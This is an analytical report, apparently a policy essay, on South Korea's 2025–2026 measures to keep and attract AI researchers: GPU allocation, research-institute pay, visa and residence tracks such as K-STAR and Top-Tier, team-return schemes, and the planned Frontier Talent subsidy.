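The state already had 10,104 GPUs in service by September 2026, bought with a supplementary budget in 2025. It had divided them among 215 projects in industry, universities, research institutes and national AI programmes, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The total does not show how many went to universities. Only 51.8% were in use, leaving nearly 4,900 idle. The remaining shortage in laboratories may therefore be due as much to how the state distributes its chips as to how many it has bought.

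Samsung SDS has supplied computing power for AI research at universities and government institutes since 20 July 2026, according to 이데일리's *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구용 GPU 인프라 공급… B300 클러스터 최초 투입* (2026). *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구 지원 서비스 개시...'B300' GPU 제공* (이, 2026) reports that researchers can use H100 GPUs and the much newer B300s until March 2027.

The other scheme is a trial of 480 B300 GPUs, which universities and research institutes share with start-ups and small firms. Each project gets 8 to 32 GPUs free for 43 days, from 30 October to 11 December, as 최 (2026) reported in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*. At most 60 projects can take part. A laboratory with 32 GPUs has about twice as many as KAIST's two H100 servers would usually hold, but it must return them after six weeks, which is long enough for an experiment but hardly for a doctorate. The government plans a full service in 2027.

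Companies in the independent foundation model project have done much better. In August 2026 the government promised each of three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, about 40 billion won worth of GPUs for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The total of 120 billion won is more than the state proposed to spend on graduate stipends in all of 2026. This allocation favours people who already have jobs at leading firms over the students Ha mentioned, although an equal split between companies and universities would make little sense because large models need many chips working together.

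In June the government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the education technology company Elice Group to run another 10,000 GPUs, at a cost of about 2 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The chips will include Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Moon Song-cheon of KAIST warned in early 2025 that state purchases would be out of date by the time they arrived, but so far the government has kept up with new models.

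### Whether money and machines keep researchers in Korea

The best evidence that computing matters comes from Choi Hong-seop, chief executive of the AI company Maum AI, who told the Asia Business Daily that researchers' careers depend partly on how many GPUs they have used. He said good researchers joined his company after it spent a year's revenue on 100 H100 GPUs. Koreans in Silicon Valley similarly told researchers that AI supercomputers and large projects might bring them home. But Choi's recruits may have come from other Korean employers, in which case Korea gained no researchers.

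The 2024 cut shows that a sudden loss of funding drives young people out of laboratories, but not that they went abroad or that more money will bring them back.

Kim Doo-hyun, a computer engineering professor at Konkuk University, said in the same article that Korea's ten AI graduate schools had produced many specialists, but that many left because foreign companies paid more. The union that called the end of the Project-Based System a failure says that, despite record budgets, mid-career researchers are still leaving the state institutes and talented young people avoid applying. It blames salaries lower than those at universities, large companies and foreign institutes.

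The union has an interest in higher pay, but parliament's science committee also saw a need for it and approved an extra 118.7 billion won for institute salaries in 2027, enough for a 10% rise. The budget ministry objected, and staff will get only the general public-sector increase of 3.9%, as 정 reported in December 2026. A presidential secretary had led them to expect more in July, but he resigned in November. The government has thus made institute salaries more secure but not much more competitive.

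Some graduates may leave Korea because they cannot find a suitable job. In September 2026 이데일리 reported that one in three master's and doctoral graduates of state-funded AI programmes was not working, and that more of these graduates were moving abroad. That third may include people who are still studying or between jobs. But if many of them are looking for work, larger scholarships will train more people for jobs that Korea does not have.

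## Visas and recruiting researchers from abroad

Korea can also make up for the researchers it loses by recruiting foreigners and Koreans who work abroad. Foreigners need a visa and, later, a secure right to stay. Korean citizens need neither, but to return they have to give up a foreign salary and often a strong team.

The November 2025 talent plan set a target of 2,000 researchers from overseas by 2030, or about 400 a year. The target includes early-career researchers and Korean scientists living abroad, according to 법무부's *세계 최고 과학자 유치 본격화* (2026), a justice ministry press release. It also covers all of science, so the government could reach it with returning biologists and newly qualified foreign chemists, without recruiting any leading AI researchers. The May 2026 press release gives no count of arrivals, and it is unclear how many people have come.

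Ha's reported remarks at the plan's launch did not deal with visas.

### Foreign graduates of Korean universities

All three visa changes in the plan mainly help Korea keep foreigners who have already studied there, rather than recruit new people. However, an easier route to residence may also make a Korean degree more attractive.

Foreigners who finish a degree without a job offer can stay on a job-seeking visa. The plan extended this stay from two years to three and their internships from six months to twelve, the Asia Business Daily reported.

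The longer job-seeking stay was still not in force eleven months later. On 7 October 2026 the justice ministry announced that it would introduce visas of up to three years for science and engineering graduates and skilled workers. The standard at the time was one to two years (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea shifts visa strategy from student recruitment to talent retention*). 윤 and 진 list the longer stay among the justice ministry's policies of September 2024, before the talent plan, so two governments have now announced it three times in about two years. It is unclear whether the longer internships have started.

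The delay probably matters little for AI research. In a 2023 survey that 윤 and 진 cite, 81.9% of 2,354 Korean AI companies said they were short of AI workers, so a strong graduate should not need three years to find a job. The extra time is more useful to people who want to learn Korean first or whose field has fewer employers.

The third change, a fast track to permanent residence and citizenship, is worth more to a researcher. Foreign graduates normally need three years on a work visa to qualify for a residence visa, and at least six years to get permanent residence. On the fast track, now called K-STAR, a university president's recommendation is enough for a residence visa. The holder does not need a job and can stay for up to five years. After three years, those who can show research results may apply for permanent residence or citizenship, according to Chonnam National University's selection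 plan, *2026학년도 K-STAR 비자트랙 선발 세부시행 계획* (2026). A young researcher can therefore join a risky start-up without losing the right to live in Korea if it fails.

The government started the fast track in January 2023. The talent plan describes it as limited to four science institutes, including KAIST, but 윤 and 진 also list a fifth, the University of Science and Technology. The decision to open it to general universities predates the November plan. The justice ministry announced it on 23 September 2025, according to EIG Law's *South Korea Expands K-STAR Visa Track to General Universities*. The ministry then designated 25 universities for three years from 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported, and by June 2026 the track covered 32, according to Jhoo's *Korea marks 1 year of visa, immigration policy reforms* (2026).

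These rules are in force, but the new universities have only begun to use them. Sungkyunkwan University's *2026-1학기 K-STAR 비자트랙 시행 안내* (2026) invited applications in July from master's graduates, doctoral graduates and postdoctoral researchers, giving priority to those with doctorates. Chonnam drew up its selection plan in August and will choose candidates twice a year from 2027. Under the three-year rule, their first recruits can apply for permanent residence in 2029 at the earliest, so it is too soon to say how many will stay.

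### Established foreign researchers

Korea created the Top-Tier visa in 2025 for people who had already made a career abroad. At first it was only for employees of companies in a few advanced industries. The government added AI to those industries that September, while Ha was senior secretary. Applicants needed a master's degree or doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities and eight years' experience, including three at a top-500 company. They also needed a salary of at least three times Korea's national income per head, or about 140 million won. That is well above what Korea's largest companies usually pay a new PhD, so the visa excluded most young researchers.

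In June 2026 the government opened it to professors and researchers, who need a recommendation from the science ministry and must meet one of four conditions:

- a major international prize, or a recommendation from someone who has won one;
- a place on a list of the most highly cited researchers, or a paper that a journal such as *Science* or *Nature* has singled out;
- patents registered in the United States, Japan and Europe, a patent that forms part of an international standard, or at least 1 billion won in licence income over three years;
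- five years' experience and a senior post, such as assistant professor at a top-100 university or lead researcher at a top-500 company's laboratory.

The second condition suits AI less well than biology or physics, because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. The fourth is more useful for them. A committee of the two ministries can also recommend promising people who meet none of the conditions, and this route may matter most for AI, where someone can do important work within a few years of a doctorate.

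Successful applicants get a residence visa within two weeks and can apply for permanent residence after three years instead of five. Their spouses can work freely, and they can bring their parents and a domestic helper. The science ministry also offers practical help, such as an interpreter at the immigration office. The government expects to issue 350 of these visas by 2030.

Holders of the K-Tech Pass, a related scheme for industry, pay half the usual income tax for up to ten years, can borrow for housing on the same terms as Koreans, and can send their children to international schools outside the normal quota. In July 2026 the trade ministry added a track that assesses candidates individually, because the fixed requirements had not matched what companies wanted, according to 산업통상부's *기업의 해외인재유치를 돕는다! K-Tech Pass 신규 트랙 개시* (2026). The tax cut in effect raises pay at the state's expense,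 by more for higher salaries, but it does not bring a Korean offer close to a competing offer ten times its size.

An older offer, special citizenship for people of outstanding talent, has had limited success. Korea has granted it to 458 people since 2011, about 30 a year across all fields, according to *How Korea's special citizenship for outstanding foreign talent works* (Bahk, 2026). Recipients can keep their other nationality if they promise not to use it in Korea. Only 203 recipients were foreigners, and the other 255 were former Koreans, which suggests that family and language ties attract people more than citizenship does.

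### Koreans working abroad

The state was recruiting Koreans abroad before the talent plan. In June 2025 KAIST and three other science institutes launched InnoCORE, a research group meant to keep Korean AI talent at home and attract people from overseas. It aimed to hire up to 200 postdoctoral researchers and held job fairs in Boston, New York and Silicon Valley, according to ACerS Bulletin, the magazine of the American Ceramic Society. KAIST announced the group one day after Ha was appointed senior secretary, so he did not initiate it in that post.

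The science ministry began holding its own recruitment events in the United States in October 2025 and extended them to Europe in July 2026, as 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 글로벌 우수인재 유치전 유럽으로 확대*. At the first European event, in Toulouse, 28 Korean organisations, half of them government research institutes, offered Korean scientists jobs and joint research.

K-Tech Pioneers, which the ministry launched on 10 July 2026, supports whole teams. It selected 20 teams of Koreans abroad: ten from the western United States, six from the east and four from Asia. AI is the largest field, and others include robotics, biotechnology and space, according to *한인 기술인재 국내복귀 사업 시동...정부 밀착 지원* (박, 2026).

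The scheme finds each team potential customers among Korean companies. The team and the company first test whether the technology works for the company, then develop it together. The state also arranges legal, patent and accounting advice, and introduces the teams to venture capital funds and a state credit guarantor. This support is for founders rather than researchers. A ministry official called the participants start-up talent, and the head of the agency that runs the scheme hoped they would grow into "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars.

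Moving a whole team addresses one of the causes Ha gave for the outflow, because researchers come with their colleagues. But the ministry says the aim is both return and collaboration, so a team might open a Korean office and keep its best engineers in California. It is unclear how many people the 20 teams include or how many have moved.

### The Generative AI Frontier Talent programme

The most direct attempt to bring back AI researchers is due to start in 2027 and run until 2030. Money Today's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* describes it from a science ministry document obtained through the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party lawmaker. The ministry wants leading AI researchers and developers of Korean nationality to leave their jobs abroad and join Korean AI companies. It calculated the first year's budget like this:

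20 people × 1.5 billion won a year × 10/12 of a year = 25 billion won

The "15 billion won" in the English headline is a translation error. At 15 billion won per person per year, 20 people would cost 250 billion won over ten months, ten times the budget.

The 1.5 billion won is a budgeting unit that covers research costs as well as pay, and the ministry has yet to decide what companies may spend it on. Both the amount and the number of people could change.

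The ministry puts 25 billion won into the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which invests it in AI companies, and the companies then recruit and pay the researchers. Because the money is an investment rather than a grant, a company may have to give up some ownership in return.

The programme resembles the pay subsidy that Kim Seong-hoon of Upstage asked for in February 2025. His company could now benefit, because the ministry names developers of independent foundation models as recipients. Spending the whole 1.5 billion won on pay would cover three-quarters of the 2 billion won gap Kim described, but leave nothing for research. Korean companies will probably have to add money of their own, since the Chinese company Xiaomi reportedly offered about 2 billion won a year to Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model.

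After the first year, the budget would cover only 16 or 17 people, because the government's medium-term plan keeps it at 25 billion won a year and 20 people would cost 30 billion for a full twelve months. Even 20 would roughly offset only one year of Korea's net loss of leading AI authors and inventors, as estimated from Stanford's figures. Still, the programme is a reasonable bet at this price, because a few people who have trained the largest models at OpenAI or Google could teach a Korean team methods that those companies do not publish.

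Nothing published shows that Ha was involved in this programme or in K-Tech Pioneers. Money Today and 박 do not mention him. K-Tech Pioneers began ten weeks after he resigned as senior secretary, though officials may have prepared it while he was still in office. The idea behind the Frontier Talent programme predates his appointment. In February 2025 the previous government's AI committee discussed giving an elite national AI team research money and other support to recruit world-class people, according to 윤 and 진.

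### Separate support from separate ministries

In October 2026 the newspaper Segye Ilbo found that the state still offered AI talent separate kinds of support. 이 (2026), in *비자·연구비·GPU까지 늘렸지만… AI 인재 지원은 아직 ‘따로따로’*, acknowledged that policy had moved beyond visas and headcounts to include settlement, research money, teams and GPUs. Five days earlier, in *비자 발급하던 정부가 이력서를 뒤진다* (2026), the same reporter had described how governments competing for talent now look for candidates themselves, match them with a university or company, and offer research money, residence and help with settling as one package. Some also help a leading scientist's whole team to move.

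Korea's arrangements largely fit the criticism. The trade ministry handles Top-Tier candidates from industry, the science ministry recommends professors and researchers, and the justice ministry issues the visas. The Frontier Talent money will go through a bank, and researchers get GPUs through separate schemes. Researchers at the science ministry's events complained that information on jobs, grants and visas was scattered, so in July 2026 the ministry began testing a website that brings it together.

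But the criticism applies less to visas and settlement, which the K-Tech Pass already combines. It also applies less to companies than to universities. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have state-funded GPUs and may receive Frontier Talent money, so they can offer recruits funding and computing time together. A foreign professor may get a visa in two weeks and then have to apply separately for a grant and for computing time.

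Gi-Wook Shin, a sociologist at Stanford University, proposes a more drastic solution in Stanford FSI's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future*. He wants a Ministry of Human Resources that would take over universities from the education ministry, research from the science ministry and support for foreign workers from the labour ministry. He points to Singapore, which created a Ministry of Manpower in 1998. But his list leaves out the justice ministry, so the new ministry would still depend on it for visas. A reorganisation on that scale could also delay schemes that are only now starting.

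### Return or links from abroad

Shin also questions how much Korea should rely on bringing people home. He distinguishes "brain circulation", in which people return after studying or working abroad, from "brain linkage", in which they stay abroad but help their home country through contacts and joint work. His model for linkage is India, which treats its emigrants as a "brain bank". He thinks Koreans who have left are unlikely to take jobs in Korea again but could still work with people there. He doesn't want Korea to give up on return, though, and warns that a sharp drop in returning Koreans would make the country less competitive.

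China's experience supports Ha's view about the very best people. He writes that about 80% of Chinese who went abroad have returned since the 2000s, but that the top tier hesitated to give up the careers they had built. China then turned to building links with that group. The Frontier Talent programme targets the same kind of people, but a much smaller state backs it.

윤 and 진 recommend generous research or start-up funding for Koreans who return, and joint projects and advisory roles for those who don't. Korea already has some links of this kind, including an AI research laboratory it opened in the United States in 2024. The civil service ministry is also adding Koreans abroad to a national database of experts, according to *글로벌 인재, 유치에서 연결로* (2026), an opinion article in Seoul Shinmun. The article's examples, which include a professor in Istanbul and international advisers to Korea's war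 memorial organisation, have little to do with training language models.

Links with researchers abroad cost little, since nobody has to match an American salary to arrange a joint paper. They suit professors, who can usually choose their collaborators, much better than staff at OpenAI or Google, who know valuable secrets and whose employers are unlikely to let them advise a Korean rival. Occasional advice is also a poor substitute for someone who runs experiments every day and trains younger colleagues. Shin concedes that India remains vulnerable to brain drain despite its links. Paying researchers to return is therefore worthwhile for the independent foundation models, even if few accept, while links are the better use of money in academic research.

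Ha has not taken a clear side in 2026. In *하정우 "韓 AI 선도국 진입, 독자 모델·인프라 투자 결실…이제 진짜 승부"*, 장 (2026) reported that Ha wrote on Facebook on 20 October that he would work to help Korean AI companies and talent "leap" onto the global stage. He did not call on Koreans abroad to come home. This sounds closer to Shin's view than to a campaign for return, but Ha was talking about Korean success in world markets, not about Koreans employed by Google. According to 안, Ha said in September that the state should provide legal and financial support while companies do the research and invest in it. The Frontier Talent programme divides the work similarly, though Ha did not mention recruitment from abroad.
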